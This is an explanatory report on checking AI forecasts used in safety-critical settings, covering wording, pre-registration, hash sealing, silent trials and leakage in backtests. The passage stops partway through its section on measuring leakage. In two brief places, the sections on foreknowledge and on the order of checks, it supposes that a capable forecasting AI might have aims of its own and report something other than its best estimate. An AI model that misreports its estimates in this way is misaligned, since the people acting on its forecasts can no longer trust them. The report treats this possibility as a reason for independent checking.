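# How to check and rely on forecasts made by AI systems in safety-critical settings

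## What a machine forecast claims and what counts as checking it

A machine forecast is a probability, or a range of values, that an AI system gives for an outcome not yet known. Hospitals use systems that forecast sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Weather services use others to forecast storms and floods, and startups sell forecasts of political and economic events to hedge funds and governments. When a forecast helps decide whether a nurse calls a doctor or a town evacuates its care homes, the people acting on it need to know what it means and what evidence would support it. Meteorologists call comparing forecasts with what later happened "verification", and most of the vocabulary for checking forecasts comes from them. Arguments over how to do it are as old as routine weather forecasting, according to *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a note from the US weather agency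 NOAA.

### Three kinds of forecaster

Many forecasters in daily use are models trained to predict one outcome. A typical example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the hospital software company Epic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes it as an ensemble of decision trees that combines 66 variables and gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold that each health system chooses. A higher score means higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean that 40 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis. A hospital that wants a forecast in the strict sense has to find out from its own records how often sepsis follows a score of 40, and within how many hours. Many weather models are also trained to predict one outcome, with the advantage that their forecasts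 can be checked against new outcomes every day.

A language-model forecaster, by contrast, is built from a general language model that answers forecasting questions in words and probabilities, often after searching for evidence. A 2026 article in the Hindustan Times says these systems read the news and make sense of data much as human forecasters do, but more broadly and faster. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design as a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start helper agents. The same system can take questions on subjects as different as central banks and outbreaks.

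That breadth makes the system harder to assess, because its track record is spread thinly over unrelated subjects. The language model also does not always make the forecasts more accurate. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) find that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate series of numbers better than specialised models do. They cite one study in which removing the language model from several forecasters left accuracy unchanged or improved it. For a river with decades of gauge readings, a specialised model is therefore the natural comparison. A language-model forecaster is more useful where the evidence is in reports, filings and announcements.

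The oracle is so far mostly an idea, and it concerns AI far more capable than today's. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) uses the word for a system whose designers have confined it so that it can affect the outside world only by answering questions. Its answers can still do harm because people act on them, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Earlier writers wanted to confine a finished superintelligence, but in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the system so that it never develops preferences about what its answers bring about. They call such a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and are not influenced by the effects they might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data or computation, so even a successful oracle would need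 the same accuracy checks as a sepsis alarm.

### The parts of a forecast

Suppose the duty officer of a flood office reads on Monday morning, "80% chance that this river floods by Friday." Nobody could mark this forecast right or wrong as written. If water covers a riverside meadow on Thursday night, colleagues will disagree about whether that counts as a flood. A checkable forecast has five parts, and this one has at most three. The place and figures in the right-hand column are invented.

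| Part | In the sentence | In a form that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "this river floods" | the level at the Mill Bridge gauge reaches 4.5 metres |
| Probability | "80%" | 0.80 |
| Horizon | "by Friday" | from Monday 09:00 to Friday 24:00, local time |
| Information date | missing | Monday 09:00; nothing published later may inform the forecast |
| Settling rule | missing | the river agency's published gauge record; if the gauge fails, the next gauge downstream |

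The clause about a failed gauge matters because gauges are most likely to fail in severe floods. A rule that excluded those cases would leave out the outcomes the flood office cares about most.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, pose yes-or-no questions, each with a forecast date and a named source that determines the answer. One question, dated 1 July 2026, asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office's release of 13 August gives the answer. By 1 July the quarter was over, but nobody had published the figure. Whether information falls before or after the information date depends on when it becomes public, and the forecaster has to predict the published figure.

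Much of the work is identifying exactly which event a forecast is about. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), another test environment, the instructions to the language-model forecasters state that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however sound the reasoning. For some questions, the event is easy to identify. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes one that asks whether the daily average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand Auvergne Airport will be higher on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December. Another in the same set asks whether Ukraine will regain control over Crimea before the end of 2024, which requires someone to decide first what counts as control.

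A system that updates continually produces many forecasts for the same case. The sepsis model, for example, produces 480 scores for a patient who stays five days. The assessor has to decide before the test whether to measure accuracy per patient or per score, because a system can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

### Why one outcome proves so little

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a river will flood by Friday, and the river doesn't flood. The forecast allowed a 20% chance of that. If the system gives many floods an 80% chance, about one in five should not happen.

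A single outcome can still help compare two forecasters. If one gave an 80% chance of rain on Friday and another gave 30%, they gave a dry Friday chances of 20% and 70%. A dry Friday is therefore 3.5 times as likely under the lower forecast, which is some evidence for that forecaster but hardly enough to justify changing suppliers.

The meteorologists' guide *Forecast verification* explains that the remedy is to judge a set of forecasts against the matching set of outcomes. The number of forecasts matters more than intuition suggests. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance of flooding ten times and the river floods six times. If the true chance were 80% each time, six or fewer floods would still occur in about one in eight such series. If the system gives 80% fifty times and the river floods thirty times, the flood rate is the same, but a result that low or lower would occur by chance in only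 about one in a thousand series. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Forecasts for fifty gauges under one storm are not, so they provide an amount of evidence closer to one case than to fifty.

A series of forecasts can be checked for calibration and resolution, which a single forecast cannot. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. Resolution is how far the probabilities separate cases with different event frequencies. (Forecasting platforms also use "resolution" for the moment when an answer becomes official. This report uses the word in its meteorological sense and calls an outcome "settled" once it is known and recorded.) A forecaster can have calibration without resolution, or resolution without calibration. If the river floods in one wet-season week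 in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every week has perfect calibration but no resolution, and can't help the duty officer tell riskier weeks from safer ones. Another forecaster might say 90% before weeks in which the river floods half the time and 30% before weeks in which it almost never does. Those probabilities are badly calibrated, but they separate riskier weeks from safer ones, and someone with enough past cases can correct them.

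A long series of forecasts can still mislead if it mixes different kinds of cases. Wang and colleagues tested agents built on eight language models, using a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The agents averaged 63.2 on health questions and 49.8 on weather questions. A flood office that saw only the overall score could not have told that the agents did no better on weather than answering 50% every time.

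### Foreknowledge and the four claims

People who call a forecaster good often mean that it has foreknowledge. Foreknowledge is information about an outcome that the forecaster has before the outcome occurs and that its users could not get from the base rate or from other forecasts they already have. The base rate is how often the event happens in the relevant group of cases, such as flooding in one wet-season week out of ten. Foreknowledge does not require certainty. Whether a forecast provides it depends on the user, since the same forecast may be new information to a village without a flood service but not to a flood service.

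High accuracy alone does not show that a forecast is useful. *Forecast verification* gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little value. Anyone could make the same forecast from the base rate. Assessors therefore compare a system with a baseline, a readily available alternative forecast that the system has to beat. The NOAA note lists the usual baselines for weather: the long-term average, the assumption that conditions will not change, and another office's forecasts. For elections or wars, Xu and colleagues name forecasting crowds, expert human forecasters and market prices.

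Praise for a forecasting system tends to run together four claims that need separate evidence:

- It beats the base rate.
- It beats the best forecast already available.
- Its forecasts come early enough for someone to act.
- Acting on them improves results.

Each of these can hold while the next fails, as the river example shows. In the wet season, a system forecasts a 42% chance of flooding for one week in five and 2% for the other weeks, and floods occur about that often. These forecasts are better than giving every week the base rate of 10%, because they separate riskier weeks from safer ones. But the regional flood service publishes the same probabilities for free, and the system may simply be repeating them. If the system had an upstream sensor that the flood service lacks, its forecasts could become the best available. They would still be too late for the riverside care home if they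 came only two hours before the water, because moving the residents takes six. A day's warning would give the staff enough time, but the residents would still be there when the river rises if no other home had beds, or if earlier false alarms had led the staff to wait.

The items on the list do not strictly build on one another. A forecast no better than the flood service's can help people whom the service does not reach. *Forecast verification* describes a weather model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots. Its forecasts lose points on most standard measures but may be very valuable to a forecaster writing a public warning. A system can also score slightly worse than the flood service overall and still have foreknowledge, if it catches floods that the service misses.

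Meteorologists have long distinguished between a forecast being right and being useful. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (it matches what happened) and value (users gain from it). Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his remark that forecasts have no intrinsic value and acquire it by influencing decisions. *Predictability past predictability present* adds that value also depends on whether anyone can take mitigating action. Consistency is rarely an issue with a thermometer or a sepsis model, but it is a serious concern with an oracle that might have reasons to report something other than its best estimate.

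Most published results about AI forecasters address the top half of the list. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. Neither contest tested whether anyone could have acted on the answers or would have gained by doing so. Wang and colleagues state that good performance on their benchmark is not evidence of fitness for high-stakes use. Hospitals already have an example of a model that predicts well but is hard to use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the Epic model is good at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who do not, but that a low share of its alarms are correct and its alert burden is high.

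### Testing on the past and on the future

An assessor can build up a series of forecasts with known outcomes in two ways. The first is a prospective test, in which the assessor records the forecasts before the events happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this the ideal way to evaluate a forecaster, and *ForecastBench* (2024) uses it, continually adding new questions about future events. The drawback is that the assessor must often wait weeks or months for the outcomes, and for some questions years.

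A backtest avoids the wait by asking the system about past events as of an earlier date. Wang and colleagues did this with 287 questions, all dated 1 July 2026, and let the agents search only an archive from before that date and web pages screened for later information. Screening doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the forecast date also has to fall after the training cutoff, the reported end date of the model's training data. A backtest is a quick way to reject a poor system, but a good result is weaker evidence because the system may have had the answer. For a safety-critical use, a good result should lead to a prospective test before anyone relies on the forecasts.

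### The order of checks

An assessor does best to start by recording the forecasts, with all five parts, before the outcomes are known, because all the later work is worthless without that record. The next step is to check for leakage, which is information about the outcome that reaches the system by a route that will not exist in real use. Even the best score is worthless if the system had the answer. Only after these two steps is it useful to measure calibration and accuracy, and to check whether the result is better than luck, the base rate or a copied forecast would have produced.

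That may be nearly enough for the river, since floods recur and a forecast does not affect whether they happen. Other uses need more checks. When outcomes are few or decades away, the assessor has to look for indirect evidence. When people react to a forecast, releasing it may change the outcome it describes, as when a predicted bank run starts one. A very capable forecaster may also have aims of its own, and good scores on harmless questions would not rule that out. The assessor then checks whether the people who receive the forecast make better decisions with it than without it. The findings go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody has to reopen the case whenever the model, the river or the flood office changes.

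## Recording the forecast before the outcome

*The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes the history of earthquake prediction as "riddled with controversies, disputes and biased inferences", many of which peer review has not been enough to settle. To address this, the Collaboratory (CSEP), an international project, has since 2007 collected forecasts before the earthquakes happen and compared them with the earthquake record under rules that everyone accepted beforehand. Most of those rules can be applied to any machine forecast.

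### Wording a forecast so that it can fail

Suppose a company announces, "Our AI sees a strong earthquake near Los Angeles in the coming weeks." If a magnitude 4.6 earthquake shakes a town 150 kilometres away in the sixth week, the company can claim a hit. If nothing happens, it can say that the weeks in question are still to come. Here is a version that an assessor could mark, with an invented probability:

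> There is a 4% probability that at least one earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or more, with its epicentre within 100 km of Los Angeles City Hall, begins between 00:00 UTC on 1 November and 24:00 UTC on 30 November 2026. The US Geological Survey's catalogue, as it stands on 31 December 2026, determines the outcome. If it lists several magnitudes for one earthquake, the catalogue's preferred value counts. If the catalogue is offline that day, the next day it is available counts.

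The date for reading the catalogue matters because seismologists revise magnitudes as more data come in. A 5.0 can become a 4.9 within days, and without a fixed date each side could pick the version that favoured it. Schorlemmer and colleagues list errors in the recorded times, places and magnitudes of earthquakes among the limitations of their tests.

Loose tolerances can make a weak forecast look successful. According to UA.News' *Scientists report 83% match rate in China earthquake study*, researchers linked 83% of 12 suspected areas to an earthquake that followed within three months. The calculated epicentres were on average about 280 km from the real ones. How impressive the 83% is depends on how often earthquakes strike areas that large anyway. If qualifying earthquakes occur at random times and average two a year within a 280 km radius, a forecast made without any foreknowledge has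 a 39% chance of matching at least one in a three-month window. With twice the radius and the same density of earthquakes, the chance is 86%. Forecasters therefore have to specify the radius, time window and magnitude range from the start.

Before each CSEP earthquake forecasting experiment, the participants agree on the region, its division into cells and magnitude classes, the forecast period, the input data, the source of the observations and the measures of success. Modellers must specify their forecasts "with zero degrees of freedom", and neither they nor the testers may reinterpret the observations later.

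Many events that matter for safety have no catalogue that records whether they happened. A hospital that tests sepsis alarms has to decide whether a doctor's diagnosis, a laboratory criterion or a billing code counts as sepsis, and the three will give different answers for some patients. Questions about wars and elections are even harder to settle. For these the assessor should name an arbiter with no stake in the result, a date by which the arbiter decides, and the conditions under which a question is void. The forecaster must have no say in voiding questions, since it could find ambiguity mainly in the ones it forecast badly. A simple way to test a draft question is to invent a dozen outcomes, several borderline, and have two people separately decide how each would settle the question. If they disagree on any, the wording needs more work.

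### Registering every forecast, not only the successes

Even well-worded forecasts are not evidence of skill if the forecaster chooses afterwards which ones to show. In one old fraud, a tipster writes to 1,024 people about a share price, telling half of them that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. When the price rises, he writes again only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After the second week, 256 people have seen two correct predictions. After the tenth, one person has seen ten, and the tipster offers to sell her a subscription.

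Someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten calls right in a row, so a recipient who has seen the tipster do this has good reason to be impressed. But she can't see that he made 1,024 attempts. Over the ten weeks he sent 2,046 predictions, and exactly half of them were right.

Selective reporting also happens without any intent to deceive. A developer tries forty prompts on a language-model forecaster and reports the best one. A vendor runs the same question five times, gets answers between 35% and 70%, and keeps the one that seems most sensible. A flood office leaves out the nights when the system was down, which were also the nights of the worst storms. Statisticians can correct for many simultaneous tests, but only if they know the number of attempts, which requires a complete register.

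Before the first forecast, the register should therefore fix:

- the list of questions, or a mechanical rule for generating them, chosen by the assessor and not by the vendor;
- the exact version of the system, the number of runs per question and the way of combining them;
- which forecast counts when the system updates its answer every hour;
- what counts as the forecast when the system gives none, for example the base rate;
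- the date on which the series ends, so that nobody can stop while ahead.

A test's rule on updating forecasts can determine whether its results are meaningful. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that one-year earthquake forecasts in Japan became meaningless after the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, because the earthquakes it triggered dominated the rest of the year. Letting every model update on the same terms after each large earthquake avoids this problem.

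### Sealing a forecast with a hash

Some forecasters can't publish in advance. A fund may have paid for exclusive use, or publication might change the outcome. They can still prove later what they forecast, by publishing a kind of fingerprint of it:

1. Write the complete forecast in a file, with the question's wording and the probability.
2. Have a computer generate a random string of, say, 64 characters and add it to the file.
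3. Run the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. This yields a short code, the hash. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.
4. Publish the hash before the forecast period begins, in a dated place that the forecaster cannot edit, and keep the file.
5. Once the question is settled, publish the file with its random string. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

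A rival who knows the wording of the Los Angeles question could work out the forecast from its hash by guessing the probability. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100%, and a laptop can hash all 101 versions in well under a second to see which one matches. Adding a random string to the file prevents this because the rival would also have to guess the string, which no computer could do in any useful time.

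A matching hash shows that the file existed when the hash was published, provided that nobody can construct two files with the same hash. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) described how a fraud could exploit a weak hash function, using the example of a "Nostradamus" who publishes the hash of his predictions, including closing stock prices, in a newspaper advertisement. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) demonstrated such a fraud in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. In November 2007 they published a hash made with the older function MD5 and announced that it belonged to their correct prediction of the next president. They had prepared twelve documents with that hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama and John McCain. They had to construct eleven matches, each of which took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC. Cryptographers still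 regard SHA-256 as safe against this kind of attack.

Even a secure hash function doesn't stop a forecaster from publishing hashes of twelve contradictory forecasts and later revealing only the one that came true. The remedy is a complete register whose operator checks who the forecasters are, accepts one hash per forecaster for each question, and gives the worst possible score to any forecast that its owner fails to reveal. A hash also can't show that the AI system produced the forecast, since an employee could have typed in the number.

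### Three ways to run the test

An assessor can know that the forecasts came from the system only if they have some control over who runs it. Current designs differ mainly in this respect.

| Design | Who runs the system | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration | the developer, who posts each forecast or its hash | little beyond keeping the register | the developer can change the system, or correct its answers by hand, during the test |
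| Frozen model at a third party | an independent testing centre | staff, computers and a common format for all entrants | the developer has to hand over the software, and the version under test ages |
| Silent trial | the organisation that would use the system, with the output hidden from those who decide | integration with live data and months of waiting | the result holds for one site and says nothing about how people would use the forecasts |

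CSEP normally uses the second design. Modellers submit their source code, and the testing centre installs it and generates the forecasts automatically, so that the model does not change during testing. By 2018 four centres had tested more than four hundred models and model versions. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that forecasts made elsewhere, such as those of government agencies, seldom fit the required format, and that possible biases in undocumented forecasts remain a problem even when the centre logs every version.

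Most language-model forecasters rely on a model that runs on its vendor's computers. The vendor can replace that model without changing its name, or withdraw it halfway through the test. An assessor can ask for a fixed version and a contractual promise to keep it available until the last question is settled. If the vendor refuses, the test covers a service that changes over time, and its result may not hold for a later version.

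Hospitals have the most experience with silent trials. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model that uses ultrasound images to forecast whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery (*The silent trial*, 2022). The outcome was whether the child had surgery, so showing the scores to the clinicians could have made the forecasts come true. Between August and December 2020, the clinicians treated patients as usual while separate researchers recorded the scores.

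The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from its original data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the new patients the AUROC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney. The main cause was the file format. The model was trained on JPEG images, but the new ones were PNG files, and saving them as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger on average, but adjusting for age and for the side of the affected kidney barely helped.

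The repaired figure was no longer prospective, because the researchers had used the same 523 kidneys to find the fault. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, in which it reached 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version. Assessors should likewise restart the count of prospective cases whenever the system changes, even if the change looks like a technical fix.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a large silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The team stored forecasts for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, making each one when the patient arrived and hiding it from clinicians. The quality of silent trials varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for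 conducting them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patients. Project CANAIRI, an international group, is working on guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Registered prospective tests of AI are still rare in medicine. An analysis reported by HealthDay (2026) found that only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial.

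A silent trial at the place where the system will work is usually the best choice for safety-critical uses, because faults such as problems with the image format appear only there. The main reason to distrust the results is that the organisation keeps its own records. It can address this by sending a hash of each day's log to an outsider, which takes very little effort and makes later editing detectable.

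### What earthquake tests have found

A CSEP forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes in each map cell and magnitude class. For instance, it might give 0.0002 for one cell tomorrow and a hundred times that, 0.02, for a cell beside a recent large shock. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that during major aftershock sequences, the better models raise the probability a hundredfold to a thousandfold compared with models whose forecasts don't change over time. Even so, the probability for a particular place and day can be a few per cent or less.

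The largest set of prospective results comes from California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* evaluates 27 models that ran automatically from August 2007 to August 2018 and produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts. In that time, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. About 95% of the models gave forecasts consistent with the observed magnitudes and two-thirds with the locations, but only a quarter with the number of earthquakes. Early results in Bayona's *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* indicate that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, have released the forecasts of 25 models and software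 to score them, so anyone can now check such findings.

Prospective tests have also contradicted expectations. In California, the locations of past earthquakes, including many small ones, predicted moderate and strong earthquakes over five to ten years better than many models based on geological faults or ground deformation did. The same result from a backtest would have been less convincing.

The best-known claim for AI in earthquake forecasting comes from a 30-week trial in China. *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* (University of Texas at Austin, 2023) reports that the university's algorithm correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes a week before they happened. The system issued weekly forecasts from real-time seismic data. It predicted 14 earthquakes within about 200 miles of the estimated location and "at almost exactly the calculated strength", missed one, and gave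 eight false warnings.

The announcement's figure of 70% of earthquakes does not match those counts. The system predicted 14 of 15 earthquakes, or 93%, and 14 of its 22 warnings were correct, or 64%. The 70% may instead be the share of weeks the system got right. If the 14 hits, the miss and the eight false warnings all fell in different weeks, the system correctly gave no warning in the remaining seven. It would then have been right in 21 of 30 weeks, or 70%. That is a reasonable measure, but it is not the share of earthquakes predicted.

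The trial was prospective, which is a great merit, but its tolerances were wide. A circle with a radius of 200 miles is larger than Poland, and "almost exactly" should be replaced with a number. UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Forecasting Earthquakes With AI* (2024) also states that the system came first out of 600 designs. If 600 designs with no skill each made ten calls at even odds, there would be a 44% chance that at least one got all ten right. Matching the place and strength of 14 earthquakes is much harder than calling ten coin tosses, so this doesn't show that the winner was lucky. But its contest score probably overstates its skill, and a new test of the winner alone would give a fairer estimate.

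The researchers planned such a test in Texas. The New Indian Express' *Seismic challenge for AI* (2026) said the model had still not shown the same success in other tectonic regions or over longer periods. A 2025 study involving the University of Edinburgh found that other machine-learning models can forecast aftershocks within seconds, about as well as ETAS, a standard statistical model. Deutschlandfunk's *Erdbeben-Warnsignale durch KI entdecken* (2026) reported on an algorithm that groups similar small earthquakes and recognised critical foreshocks weeks to months before a large one. That result came from data on past earthquakes, so it still needs a prospective test.

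## Ruling out that the system already had the answer

A prospective test excludes most leakage by design, because the outcomes do not exist yet when the system makes its forecasts. Developers still rely heavily on backtests because they want to know quickly whether a new model or prompt forecasts better.

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, a forecasting company's account of its own methods, explains why language models are harder to backtest than older systems. A trading rule based on company earnings uses only the figures someone feeds into it, so a computer can work out what the rule would have recommended in any past year. A language model is more like a human trader. Nobody backtests human traders, because traders who now know the result of the Brexit vote can't say what they would have done before it.

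Developers therefore ask about events after the model's training cutoff, which usually leaves a window of several months. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, this window is shrinking because companies release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. A backtest on such a short period has few questions, nearly all about the near future. The answer can still reach the model through the questions, the search tool or the training data.

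### Questions that reveal their own answers

In a backtest, a forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that it has already been settled. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not have been settled as "yes" by 2025. A forecaster that can tell it is answering in 2025 can therefore answer "no" without knowing anything about her health. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way.

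Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. To measure how much such clues help, the researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no evidence about the events. It got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting platforms, it got only 55% and 59% right, where guessing gets 50%.

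An assessor can easily run the same check on any set of questions. If a weak model does well from the wording alone, the set needs replacing. A more basic safeguard is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the date of the test. For example, a flood office can test on every gauge and every week of a past season, rather than on weeks drawn from newspaper archives, which would contain mostly floods.

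### Search tools that return the future

In a backtest, developers restrict a forecaster's web searches to pages from before the information date, but these restrictions are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search, limited to January through September 2024, for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The search returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which was not announced until October. Site owners update pages without changing the date, and an old article may carry a sidebar with current headlines.

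Removing such pages does not solve the whole problem, because later events also influence which old pages a search engine ranks highly. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page in such a list is old, the forecaster can still learn from the selection which of the many things in a very large city will matter.

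Filters can also make a forecaster look better than it is by removing misleading evidence. Suppose an article published before an election predicted the wrong winner, and its publisher later added the result. A filter that discards the updated page also discards the wrong prediction, which a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

Specialised models have the same problem with revised numbers. In 2002, the energy company Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A flood model will look more accurate in a backtest than it really is if its rainfall inputs include corrections that engineers made a month after the flood.

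### Training cutoffs that are not strict

Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, but don't guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When researchers asked it for the date of Joe Biden's 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. They then added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials had announced only on 8 November. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* does not count this as a confirmed leak, because the press had already discussed a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. The test does show that an assessor can't establish what a model has learned by asking it.

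A cutoff may also cover only the main body of training data, while the developer fine-tunes the model on newer material. The hidden instructions in a consumer product can contain later news too. For example, the instructions in Claude's app reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. FutureSearch reports that it has never seen fine-tuning leak later events in its own tests, but it does not describe them. Its article also gives its main model's cutoff as July 2025 in one place and June 2025 in others. In a backtest on events from that summer, the one-month difference could determine whether the answer to a question might have been in the training data.

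The release date is a safer boundary than the cutoff, as long as the developer does not change the model or its instructions afterwards. If using the release date leaves too few questions, a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff is a reasonable compromise.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Many evaluators look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the older questions, they suspect that it memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on cases where memorisation was impossible. They tested five leading models, each only on questions settled at least 30 days after its cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median date and measured how much the model improved on the human crowd's forecasts in each half.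 Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061 in squared error, so the standard check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage.

The likely reason is recency. Training data cover the months before the cutoff densely, and what a model learned from them gradually goes out of date. A model whose training ended in August should therefore do better on questions about October than on questions about the following spring, even without leakage. Leakage also depends on how far a question is from the cutoff, so it produces the same pattern in the scores.

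Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone can never separate the two. They write the measured error as the error an honest forecast would have had, minus the reduction due to leakage:

measured error = honest error − leakage

After the cutoff, leakage is zero, so the measured error equals the honest error. Before the cutoff, an assessor can observe only the measured error. If a backtest gives a mean squared error of 0.15, the honest error could be 0.15 with no leakage, 0.20 with leakage of 0.05, or as high as 1, the largest possible squared error, with leakage of 0.85. Asking ten thousand more questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range.

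An assessor might assume that, without leakage, the system would do no worse on average than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Leakage could then account for at most 0.10. But this assumption doesn't come from the data, and even if it holds, the system could be a good forecaster or a useless one. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove there was no leakage either, because the older questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

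### How much a partial leak is worth

Leaked information can improve a model's forecast even if the model has not memorised the outcome. For example, the model may have read a report from after the event that only hints at the result. Zhang and Stadie represent the model's forecast as a weighted average of the actual outcome and the forecast it would have made without the leak, where *w* is the weight on the outcome. If the squared error without the leak is *b*, the leak reduces it by *b* × *w* × (2 − *w*).

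Take an event that happened, for which the honest forecast would have been 0.4. The honest squared error is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36.

| Share of the leaked signal absorbed (*w*) | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the gain from full memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose a model would have forecast a probability of 0.4 for an event that happened, but partial memorisation of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to 1. The resulting forecast of 0.7 looks like a sensible one from a well-informed forecaster. Yet the model's squared error falls by three quarters as much as it would with full memorisation, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately and the first moves towards the truth therefore reduce the error most.

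An assessor can also use the formula to decide which questions to examine first. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event happened, even full memorisation reduces the error by only 0.01. If the honest forecast for a flood was 0.05 and the flood came, absorbing half the signal cuts the error from 0.90 to 0.23. Leakage therefore improves the score most on surprising events, which are also the cases that matter most to a flood office. When a system appears to have anticipated a disaster that surprised everyone else, the assessor should check for leakage before treating the forecast as evidence of skill.

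Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking answers into a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including news-style documents about the events in 988 forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document stating the outcome per question lowered the squared error by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. The two copies did equally well on questions with no such documents.

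With sixty-four documents, the error fell by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error for most groups, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model took in less of the information in the documents. The formula also assumes that leaked information always points towards the truth, but early news reports sometimes don't.

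### Two ways to measure leakage

An assessor needs something to compare the scores with. Zhang and Stadie describe two methods, both meant for a fixed model that does not search the web, because a search could bring in outcomes from after the cutoff.

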